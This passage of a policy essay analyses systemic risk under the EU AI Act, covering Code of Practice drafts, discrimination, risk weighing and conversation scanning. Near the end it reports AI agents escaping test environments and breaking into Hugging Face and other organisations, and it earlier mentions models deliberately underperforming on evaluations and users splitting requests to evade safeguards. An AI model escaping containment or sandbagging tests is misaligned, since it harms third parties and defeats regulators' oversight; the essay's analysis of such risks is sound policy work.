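Brazil's bill covers dangerous capabilities in much less detail. The Senate's text bans autonomous weapons and imposes extra duties on general-purpose systems that pose a systemic risk, defined as significant harm to fundamental rights. Mass death would meet that definition because it violates the right to life. But the bill has no list of specified risks like the Code's, and it exempts development and testing before a system reaches the market. A Brazilian regulator could use the definition to act against a model that helped terrorists, but would have to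 decide for itself what to test and how much risk to accept.

### Whether separate laws leave gaps

American laws on catastrophic AI risk leave discrimination and privacy to other statutes. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or deception of consumers. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and ZwillGen (2025) describes other states' bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's civil rights regulator has rules on automated hiring, and an Illinois law bars employers from using AI that discriminates.

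This division spares biosecurity specialists from assessing hiring software and lets a legislature strengthen one law without reopening the other. But it also makes a rejected applicant's protection depend on where they live. Companies face what Kyrychenko and colleagues call fragmented enforcement, where one AI decision can break several laws at once, with a penalty under each.

A more serious gap appears when a safety measure itself interferes with a right. Suppose a developer decides to scan every private conversation for signs of a planned attack. SB 53 would require the developer to follow its published framework, but contains no test of whether the scanning is necessary or proportionate. Users who objected would have to rely on a separate privacy law, which the officials enforcing SB 53 would have no duty to consider. In the EU, the Commission supervises systemic risk and must respect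 the Charter whenever it acts.

No country has combined the protection of rights with the regulation of catastrophic risk more successfully than the EU, though several do better on particular points. California is clearer about internal use, Brazil's bill offers stronger remedies, and SAFE AI would give the government far more say over acceptable risk. South Korea has the most similar design, but its fines are too small to deter a frontier developer. Part of the EU's lead exists in law but not yet in practice, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems and has only recently been able to enforce its duties for frontier models.

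### European influence abroad and the retreat from it

The EU's most direct influence comes from the size of its market. A foreign company that offers a model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, even if it trained the model elsewhere. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that the Code's copyright commitments also extend to material on websites outside the EU. A developer that has assessed a model for the Commission has also done much of the work that California requires.

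There is also some evidence that other countries have copied the EU. Brazil's bill bans some uses of AI, defines a high-risk category, provides for impact assessments and includes a tier for systemic risk. This design is too similar to the EU's to be a coincidence. South Korea's high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk one. Leufer and Hidvegi expected other countries to copy the Act's design, and to that extent they were right. But Brazil's bill puts individual rights first, as they thought the EU should have done.

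The EU's influence on American frontier laws is harder to establish. SB 53 and the Code both make companies write safety frameworks, but the California legislature said major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so both may have built on that practice. New York then aligned its act with California's. Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 matches the EU's, though McCandlish justified it by the growing efficiency of training.

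Other governments have moved away from the EU's approach to high-risk uses. Canada's bill on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI two months later. Texas abandoned the broad impact assessments of HB 1709 for a narrower law aimed at intentional discrimination. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI in areas such as employment and lending, then postponed it before it took effect. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes development and contains no fines.

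Cost and fear of losing investment probably explain more of this retreat than any judgment about the EU's results, since the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun to apply. The retreat has also been selective. While legislators were dropping or delaying rules on hiring and lending software, American proposals on frontier models became stricter. Two of the three now before Congress go beyond the EU's requirements in some respects. MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the laboratories.

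## Which harms count as systemic

The EU AI Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, whereas California's law on frontier models leaves out discrimination. It is still unclear, however, whether the EU requires a company to examine its most powerful models for bias as thoroughly as for their ability to help with biological weapons. The dispute is about a few words in the Act's definition, and the experts who drafted the Code of Practice changed their answer while writing it.

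### Four versions of the Code

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, such as mass surveillance. The drafters were openly unsure which risks should count as systemic and asked readers what criteria should decide this.

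The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December and divided risks into two lists. Signatories had to treat the five risks on the first list as systemic. These still included discrimination, but only if it came from the model's own tendencies and not from deliberate misuse. The second list, "additional risks for consideration", included privacy violations, surveillance and sexual abuse images. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, recall that critics said this draft made discrimination optional, but only the next draft did so.

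In the third draft, of March 2025, only the four risks that appear in the final Code remained compulsory. Discrimination joined privacy on a list headed "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". A company was to select a risk from this list for full assessment only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, those that set the most advanced models apart.

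The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected a week later in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act, including the Parliament's rapporteur Brando Benifei, then wrote to the Commission that they had never meant the assessment of rights risks to be voluntary. Sixteen organisations and individuals supported them in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter that also objected to treating child sexual abuse material as an optional risk. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to defend human rights, and CAIDP, a research group on AI policy, made similar complaints about rights. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* instead criticised the choice of compulsory risks, apart from cyber offence, which it found by far the most concrete. The company feared that the compulsory risks would shut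 out smaller developers.

The drafters dropped the optional list from the final Code of July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as two tracks, one for the four specified risks and one for any others the company identifies. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the second track can include risks to fundamental rights.

Some hierarchy between risks remains, because a company can still decide that discrimination is not systemic and stop there, which it cannot do with the four specified risks. Torchio and Goodger are therefore too generous when they welcome the end of that hierarchy, though they also want the next version of the Code to list discrimination explicitly.

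### The narrow reading

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On the narrow reading, discrimination by an advanced model does not qualify if weaker models discriminate just as much.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three things that "specific" could mean:

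1. The whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism.
2. The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with a biological weapon would count if a new model helped an attacker much more than earlier ones did.
3. The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others have it too. Producing text would be enough, so discrimination and false information could easily count.

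Hacker and colleagues, who want the law to cover more, would prefer the third meaning but concede that the current law uses the second. The second meaning fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a recital that describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities. The AI Office also assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are distinctive of the most advanced models.

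The Code's drafters also gave practical reasons for the third draft, which the joint letter summarises in order to rebut them. One was that many companies already had safety frameworks built around risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a Code that followed them would be easier to comply with. Another was that risks to rights show up more clearly in a finished system than in the underlying model. A benefits agent, for example, can be tested on benefit claims, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know which decisions its customers will use it for.

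The second draft set out further criteria for choosing risks: whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. These criteria are sensible for a code that companies have to follow in practice. But the drafters applied the same criteria in December and kept discrimination on the compulsory list, so the criteria alone cannot explain why they removed it in March.

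A short list may also protect the quality of the work, because each specified risk requires measurable tiers, weeks of testing and usually outside evaluators. A company that had to do all this for thirty risks might do it badly for every one, including the few that could kill thousands of people. This is a good reason to set priorities, but it does not show that discrimination should be left off the list. Some researchers on systemic risk have included it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, presented participants with four categories of systemic risk under the Act, one of which was harmful bias and discrimination.

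Politics probably played a part as well. Torchio and Goodger report that technology companies strongly opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly said they might not sign. The joint letter expressed concern that the chairs were under great pressure to attract signatures. That may explain the timing of the change, but the legal argument has to be judged separately.

### The broad reading

CDT and the Act's negotiators think the drafters confused the question of which models belong in the upper tier with the question of what their providers must assess. Capabilities help to answer the first question. On the broad reading, upper-tier models are so widely used, or so likely to be, that any serious harm they spread at scale is systemic, even if a weaker model could cause the same harm. For example, a biased model used in a thousand hiring tools does more damage than an equally biased model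 used in one.

Several parts of the Act support this. Recital 110, in the preamble, gives harmful bias, discrimination and damage to privacy as examples of systemic risk. Providers in the upper tier must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. CDT also points to Article 41, which lets the Commission write its own specifications if technical standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. CDT argues that it would be strange to treat neglect of rights as a good reason to reject a standard but accept it in the Code.

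The structure of Article 51 is another argument against requiring every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can place a model in the tier because its *impact* matches that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities do not. Under that requirement, the provider of such a model might have nothing to assess, and the designation would be pointless.

The broad reading is weak because it gives the word "specific" almost no effect. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and a court would probably give little weight to what negotiators wrote a year after the law was passed. The negotiators also argued, correctly, that the Code could not narrow the definition because only the legislature may make the essential choices in a law. For the same reason, the Code cannot widen it.

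The second of Hacker and colleagues' three meanings therefore seems the most faithful to the text, but it does not justify the third draft. Only testing can show whether a new advanced model discriminates more than older ones.

### Whether other laws cover the rest

The drafters said in the third draft that the optional risks were "better addressed" in the AI Act's rules on systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act. The DSA is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest technology companies from abusing their position. CDT examined each of the four.

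- *The AI Act's rules on systems* cover only certain uses, and Article 9 limits risk management to what the provider of the system can reasonably fix. A firm that builds a hiring tool usually cannot retrain the model inside it. CDT adds that the draft Code did not even require the developer to tell such firms how it had looked for bias in the training data. Most of these rules also do not apply yet.
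- *The GDPR* applies to models only in some circumstances. In 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said that regulators must decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it does not, the model itself falls outside the law.
- *The DSA* requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that sells access to a model but runs no such service has no duty to make one.
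- *The Digital Markets Act* applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Some leading AI developers are not on the list, and the law does not require anyone to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Suppose a landlord pastes twenty rental applications into a chatbot and asks it to pick a tenant. Private renting is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, and the DSA does not apply unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine. Equality law prohibits the landlord from discriminating by race, but neither the landlord nor the rejected applicants are likely to notice if the model is biased against certain surnames. The developer could find out by testing the model on applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

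The drafters' claim is stronger for privacy than for discrimination. The GDPR applies directly to a developer that collects personal data for training, while the other laws on discrimination mostly bind whoever uses the model. In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Its director, Gaia Marcus, argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle built around it. The comparison is imperfect because how much a biased model matters depends on the decision it informs, but it explains why a check at the source would save thousands of customers from repeating the same test.

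### The Digital Services Act's wider idea of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues start from finance, where the term was well established before anyone applied it to AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, EU law defined systemic risk as disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. One bank's failure is an ordinary risk, but it becomes systemic if it brings down other banks. The risk depends on connections between institutions, so even a small bank can start a collapse if it is well-connected. Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the qualities of individual models, and only the most advanced ones.

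They propose four criteria instead:

- the scale and scope of the damage
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harm to individuals, such as a general loss of trust in evidence
- harm that may be irreversible
- complexity, which lets a failure spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

They then describe four levels at which such harm can arise. A fault in a single model can spread to hundreds of products that use it. Several models with similar training can fail together, as when trading systems all sell at once. A model can also be built into a platform that amplifies its output, as with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Finally, a public institution can come to depend on a model, as when police use predictions based on biased records to decide where to patrol.

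Hacker and colleagues think the DSA deals with systemic risks better than the AI Act does. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, explicitly including non-discrimination; harm to public debate, elections and security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and children. This duty applies even if a platform's technology is old, and it does not depend on showing an effect on the EU market. The AI Act's definition sets conditions on both points, which Hacker and colleagues would remove. Legislators could still spare small firms by limiting the duties to large or advanced models, but they should openly present this as a choice about whom to regulate, without implying that other models are harmless.

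Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds less difference between the two laws. Both rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, so the AI Act's reference to that market may exclude little in practice. The words "society as a whole" could cover almost any large harm. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into a very large platform is presumed to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk if the platform has met the DSA's, unless significant new risks emerge. This presumption would make little sense if "systemic risk" had entirely different meanings in the two laws.

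Hacker and colleagues' best proposal is to separate the definition of a risk from the choice of which companies to regulate. Their four criteria are less useful to a regulator, because none has a threshold. They find that discrimination, false information and environmental damage can all be systemic under these criteria, so an AI Office with limited staff would still have to decide what to examine first. The DSA's open list has faults too. Scholars cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that it leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. According to CDT, an early analysis of the platforms' first risk reports found that the platforms concentrated on harm caused by users and paid less attention to their own algorithms.

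### Three test cases

**Help with a biological weapon** counts as a systemic risk on either reading. Recital 110 mentions weapons development, and a company can measure whether its new model helps a novice more than the last one did. But on the narrow reading, the risk could stop being systemic as older models commonly come to offer the same help, even though the public would then be in more danger. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". The Code avoids it by requiring signatories to assess biological risk regardless, but a company that has not signed could still argue that the risk is no longer systemic.

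Under either reading, the protein model ESM3 is covered only if it counts as a general-purpose model, although *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it meets many of the other criteria for systemic risk.

CDT cites research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If the prejudice increases with model size, even the narrow reading should cover it. Under the broad reading, use of the model by employers and public offices across the EU would be enough.

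The wider evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues report that some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Size is also an imperfect guide to capability now that developers can make smaller models more capable. A European regulator would want the test repeated with, for example, regional accents or the German of recent immigrants.

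In this case, the narrow reading is circular. It requires a company to assess discrimination fully only if discrimination is worse in advanced models, but the company cannot know whether it is worse without testing. If the company can skip the test by assuming that discrimination is not systemic, it will never find evidence that the assumption is wrong. A modest solution would be to require a short comparison of each new model with an older one, and a full assessment if the new model did significantly worse.

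**Concentration of power** covers at least two dangers. One is economic dependence, where hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on two or three models and a fault in one model disrupts them together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts such dependence as systemic only if it can impair all or part of a sector, with serious consequences for the economy, and comes from general-purpose AI and not just from the structure of the market. The Code's second draft had put reliance on a small number of models on its additional list.

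Economic dependence is hard to include under the narrow reading, because customers can come to depend on a mediocre model if it is cheap and already part of their software. It fits easily under the broad reading, because the danger comes from the model's reach. But a single provider can't assess a problem that several competitors create together, and is unlikely to conclude that it has too many customers. Competition authorities are better placed to do that, so the drafters' point about other laws is reasonable here.

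The other danger is that a model able to do the work of thousands of officials or soldiers might let a small group govern without their cooperation. Only very capable models could do this, so the danger fits the narrow reading well. It would also threaten almost every right in the Charter. A Code that separates safety from rights has no obvious place for this danger, unless the group gains power through manipulation or a cyberattack, both of which are on the compulsory list.

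### What would settle the question

Public evidence on what companies do is limited. The joint letter reviewed the safety frameworks that the drafters had cited in March 2025. It found that only one set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination. In August 2025 METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a template for companies writing a framework under the Code. The template addresses "potential catastrophic risks", which suggests that at least one influential reader understood the Code to prioritise such risks.

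OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from BBQ, a standard bias test that measures social stereotyping, for models they released in 2025. But for a specified risk, the Code requires much more than a test score.

The AI Office is better placed to find out. Signatories have to document how they identified systemic risks, and the Commission can now demand documents from any provider in the tier. The Commission could ask each provider whether it had considered discrimination, what it had tested and why it had stopped. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who has raised the concern that providers could exploit the vague definition. The answers would show whether any provider has done so.

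The Commission could then publish guidelines on what "specific" means. In the second draft, the AI Office suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place for the list of risks, because the definition must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that have not signed the Code. The Code's next review, which Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027, is another opportunity, although companies would have to agree to any new version. The preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made clear that a gap in the Code does not release a provider from its duty under the Act to assess systemic risks.

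Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of Article 3(65). It would most likely do so when a company appeals against a Commission fine for failing to assess discrimination or another risk to rights. That could take years, because the first investigations will probably concern AI agents that hacked other organisations, and a large cyberattack is a systemic risk on either reading.

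## Can harm to rights be weighed against catastrophic risk?

A regulator who accepts that both discrimination and pandemics can be systemic risks still has to decide how much each matters. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition covers both injuries and rights violations, but the Act does not specify how to combine probability and severity.

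Whether harm to rights or catastrophic risk takes priority could affect what the AI Office investigates first. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes a contest over priorities between effective altruism, a movement that stresses humanity's long-term wellbeing, and an AI ethics tradition centred on human rights. Bertuzzi says the focus on catastrophe is gaining influence.

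### Why injuries fit the definition better than rights

The definition of risk comes from technical risk management. A lift manufacturer can count how often a brake fails and how badly people are hurt, then compare the expected injuries with the price of a better brake. Violations of dignity or equality are much harder to count. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, that the same loss matters more to some people than to others, and that the effects may spread to millions of people.

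These harms also have no common unit of measurement. Courts sometimes award money for a violation, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. But that payment compensated for a past wrong, and it does not allow the Commission to break the law again for the same amount.

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, point out that risk is a matter of degree, whereas lawyers traditionally ask whether someone has respected a right or violated it. If software rejects a job applicant because she is a woman, it has treated her unequally even if she finds a better job the next day. Malgieri and Santos propose treating interferences as a spectrum, from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and measuring their severity by several parameters, including how the people affected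 perceive them. This could help a regulator compare two intrusions on privacy, but it would help much less in comparing an intrusion on privacy with a death. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents a tool that scores the impact on each Charter right by severity and probability, but equal scores for privacy and the right to life would not show that the two harms were equally bad.

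Probability is ambiguous too, because it depends on which event the assessor chooses. If a benefits agent makes a discriminatory error once in a million decisions, the risk in any one decision is negligible, but the chance of at least one such error over five million decisions a year is more than 99%. Someone who relied only on past frequencies would assign zero probability to an event that has never happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with the help of AI. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation suits them or by not collecting data that might reveal harm.

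### Two catastrophes and 20,000 refusals

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Consider three dangers, with invented figures:

| Danger | Probability each year | Harm if it happens | Expected harm each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million deaths | 100 deaths |
| Larger catastrophe | 1 in 1 million | 100 million deaths | 100 deaths |
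| Faulty benefits agent | Certain | 20,000 wrongful refusals | 20,000 wrongful refusals |

By this measure the two catastrophes are equally bad. To compare them with the harm from the faulty agent, a regulator must decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death, and EU law does not set a number. The totals are equal if one death is as bad as 200 wrongful refusals. Many people would think a death is worse than that, since the office can repay the money later. But some claimants will lose their homes in the meantime, and a few may die.

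The calculation still helps a regulator avoid ignoring a danger just because it is unlikely, or prioritizing every scenario that involves mass death. If the smaller catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 100 million, it would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, and the refusals would clearly be more urgent.

But an average doesn't show how likely each harm is. Over 50 years, the smaller catastrophe has about a 0.5% chance of happening and the larger one about 0.005%, while the agent wrongly refuses a million claims. The larger catastrophe may also be more than 100 times as bad as the smaller one, if it destroys the institutions that survivors need to recover. An auditor can check the number of refusals, but the probability of a catastrophe is largely a guess. If the smaller catastrophe's probability is anywhere from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths range from one to 1,000.

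A court applying the proportionality test would start with the purpose of the interference. The benefits office wants to pay the right people quickly, and wrongful refusals do not serve that aim. They do not help prevent a pandemic either, so the danger of a pandemic cannot justify them, however many people it might kill. If the office replied that every system makes mistakes, the court would ask whether a less harmful arrangement, such as having an official check each refusal, would work as well. The court could decide the case without working out how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one death.

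The test is less useful to a government that has €50 million and must choose which danger to spend it on reducing, because neither choice has to interfere with anyone's rights. The government needs something like expected harm, but it should compare how much expected harm the money would prevent, rather than the size of each danger. If the money would repair the agent completely but make the smaller catastrophe only 1% less likely, the government is choosing between preventing 20,000 wrongful refusals and preventing one expected death.

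### Putting severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that expected harm alone is a poor basis for interpreting the Act, because an extremely severe harm could fall into the lowest category if it was unlikely enough. They prefer a severity-first approach, in which regulators identify the gravest harms and then estimate how likely those are. They find this order in the Act itself, where the legislature listed uses with severe effects in Annex III and a provider can then use the opt-out if its own system poses no significant risk.

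Gasiola and colleagues combine this approach with two rounds of balancing. The first weighs the harm to rights against the system's purpose, and the second weighs the reduction in risk against the cost of regulation. Ebers, by contrast, criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. Gasiola and colleagues infer their balancing largely from the exceptions to the bans, such as the one that permits emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons. These exceptions show that the legislature weighed purposes when it wrote the bans, but not that every provider may do so afterwards.

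In the example, all three dangers would probably pass the severity threshold, so nobody could dismiss the catastrophes at the outset as improbable. This improves on expected harm, but the regulator would still have to rank the three dangers. Gasiola and colleagues suggest coarse scales, such as low to very high, which show that one harm is worse than another but not by how much. They also accept that a very low probability can move a system into a lower category at the second stage, so the neglect of improbable catastrophes partly returns.

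### How much harm may remain

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this unworkable and feared that companies would stop reducing risks at an arbitrary point without explaining why. They preferred a standard of reasonableness, under which providers would have to openly justify their judgments about costs and benefits. The final Act dropped the general phrase and requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

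Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets "acceptable" risk using the industrial safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add. Because methods improve, an amount of bias that is tolerable this year might be unacceptable in three years. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical limit on bias or loss of privacy, and would use existing law as a guide. For example, if the remaining bias led to systematic discrimination, it would probably be unacceptable however much it cost to remove.

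The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") gives rights some protection, but it works less well for catastrophe. One of Teichmann's examples is an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid. If a very rare condition could still cause a power cut and nobody knew how to prevent it, the provider might argue that the risk was acceptable for now. That may be reasonable for a power cut, but if nobody knows how to keep a frontier model under control, that is a reason not to release it. ALARP does treat some risks as intolerable, however much money accepting them would save, but the Code of Practice lets companies decide where that threshold lies.

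### How much testing is proportionate

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of how much testing a regulator may demand. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. In their view, a suitable test is realistic, rigorous, specific to the risk and sensitive enough to detect changes in what a model can do. It is necessary if no less burdensome test would provide as much information. The regulator must then decide whether the information is worth the burden.

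They apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code to examine. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success proves little. BountyBench more closely resembles the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

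This is the most practical of the three proposals, but it leaves the hardest step to what Mougan and colleagues call "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". Scientists can establish what a test reveals and costs, but not how much ignorance about a biological weapon the public should tolerate. The stepwise approach also assumes that a model that fails the cheap test couldn't have passed it. A model that deliberately underperformed might never be given the harder tests, so the regulator would need to check for deliberate underperformance at the first stage too.

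In their analysis, the burden falls mainly on the company. If a safety measure burdens the public instead, the same steps can show whether it is justified.

### Scanning conversations for weapons requests

Suppose an EU law required providers of the most powerful models to scan every conversation for requests for help with biological weapons, store all conversations for two years, and report suspicious users to the police. Because the law would require the scanning, public authorities would be responsible for the interference with users' rights, and the Charter would apply.

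The measure first needs a clear legal basis. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't mention reading conversations, so it is probably too vague. The new law would have to specify what the software looks for, who may read the results and when the police become involved. The law must also respect the essence of the right to privacy. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises that essence. If the police could search every conversation, the law would be invalid, and a court would not need to weigh privacy against the risk. The hypothetical law gives the police access only to suspicious cases, so a court would probably go on to the proportionality test.

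Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim. Whether scanning a model's conversations is a suitable way to pursue it depends on how much the model would help an attacker. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring "harmful capability uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a frontier model compared with conventional tools. If a model offers little uplift, scanning its conversations protects few people. EU law also requires authorities to pursue an aim consistently, so scanning one chatbot would be hard to defend if an equally helpful model were free to download and use without supervision. But scanning does not have to stop every attacker to be suitable.

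The law is hard to justify at the third step, necessity. A provider has less intrusive options, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or blocking an answer without recording who asked. A determined attacker might get round these safeguards, for instance by splitting a request into harmless-looking questions over several weeks. That risk supports scanning conversations as they happen and keeping some suspicious ones, but it does little to justify storing everyone's conversations for two years. The two-year rule would fail the necessity test unless the government could show that real attacks would go undetected with a smaller archive.

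A court would need to know how often the software is wrong to judge the balance. Suppose people in the EU have a billion conversations with these models each year, of which 100 are serious attempts to obtain a weapon. Suppose also that the software catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 100,000 innocent conversations, more than 1,000 for every real attempt it caught. Many would come from biology students, novelists or journalists. Other people might stop asking about their health or marriages if they knew that a stranger could read the conversation.

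Scanning might also save lives. If it made the smaller catastrophe 10% less likely, it would prevent 10 expected deaths a year. But if officials assumed that the same attack could kill a billion people, the figure would rise to 10,000. They could justify almost any intrusion by imagining a larger disaster. A court should therefore demand evidence of what the scanning itself achieves, such as the results of trials with people posing as attackers. If the government multiplies a small probability by the whole population, the court should in fairness also count the loss of privacy for everyone whose conversations the software scans. The judges in *Bridges* refused to multiply a negligible intrusion by the number of people affected, but they were deciding one man's claim.

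A narrower law would have a much better chance in court. The software could look only for serious help with weapons and immediately delete its records of conversations it did not flag. A trained reviewer would examine the flagged conversations and report only credible threats to the police. An independent body would check the error rate, and users could challenge a suspension. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed governments to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security, and only for as long as strictly necessary. A chatbot has to process a user's words to answer, so scanning them may be less intrusive than scanning a private letter. But a court might still require the law to expire unless the government could show that the threat continued.

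### Identity checks and limits on publishing weights

Identity checks interfere less with privacy than scanning does, because nobody has to read the conversations. But they end anonymity, which matters to a dissident or to someone asking about an illness, and they exclude people without the right documents. They are easiest to justify for a specific dangerous function, such as detailed help with modifying viruses. A laboratory could then vouch for its researchers, and everyone else could still ask the chatbot ordinary questions without showing a passport.

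Limits on publishing a model's weights (its parameters) restrict scientific freedom and the freedom to conduct a business, especially for researchers and small companies that cannot afford to train a large model. They can also concentrate power in the few companies that keep their models closed. But a developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without scanning or identity checks. The irreversibility of publication supports caution, but a general ban would go too far. A government could instead require developers to test whether users can remove a model's safeguards, and forbid publication only if the model would then give substantially more help in causing catastrophic harm than models already available.

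Restrictions on model weights and the scanning of chatbot conversations depend on each other. If powerful weights are freely available, scanning conversations on commercial chatbots achieves less and becomes harder to justify. If governments restrict the weights, more people have to use services that can monitor them, so protecting their privacy there matters more.

### Rights as a limit and a reason

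Rights both justify safety policy and limit it. The right to life gives governments a reason to prevent mass killing, while privacy and freedom of expression restrict how they may do so. A judge of the European Court of Human Rights made a similar point about terrorism in a separate opinion reproduced on the legal database Lexploria. The judge cited Robert Badinter, a former French justice minister, who warned that terrorism threatens human rights twice, through the attacks and through the measures governments take against them.

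Governments may weigh qualified rights against public safety, as in the scanning example, but not absolute rights. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi to Tunisia because it considered him a security threat. Saadi said he would be tortured there. Britain joined the case to support Italy, and Amnesty International reported that both governments wanted to balance the risk to the individual against the danger he posed to the community. The European Court of Human Rights refused, because the danger Saadi posed did not make torture any less likely. It also refused to require stronger proof of the risk of torture from people the state considered dangerous.

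Probability still mattered in that case, because the court had to find a real risk of ill-treatment. Once it had, no benefit to the public could outweigh that risk. The same rule would apply to a man suspected of using a stolen AI model to design a pathogen. A European government could arrest him, search his laboratory and put him on trial. But even if it believed he might kill a million people, it could not deport him to a country where he faced a real risk of torture.

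## Does the Act reach models before they are released?

Most duties in the AI Act begin when a company puts a product on the market, but a frontier model can become dangerous earlier, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covered those tests.

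### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that two OpenAI models were involved and that the company called the event an unprecedented security incident. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

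*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes two similar cases. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

Hugging Face became a victim without having to buy or use an OpenAI product, which is the difficulty for a law that mainly regulates what companies supply to other people.

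### What the Act says about its scope

Article 2(1) covers companies, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or put AI systems into service in the EU. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

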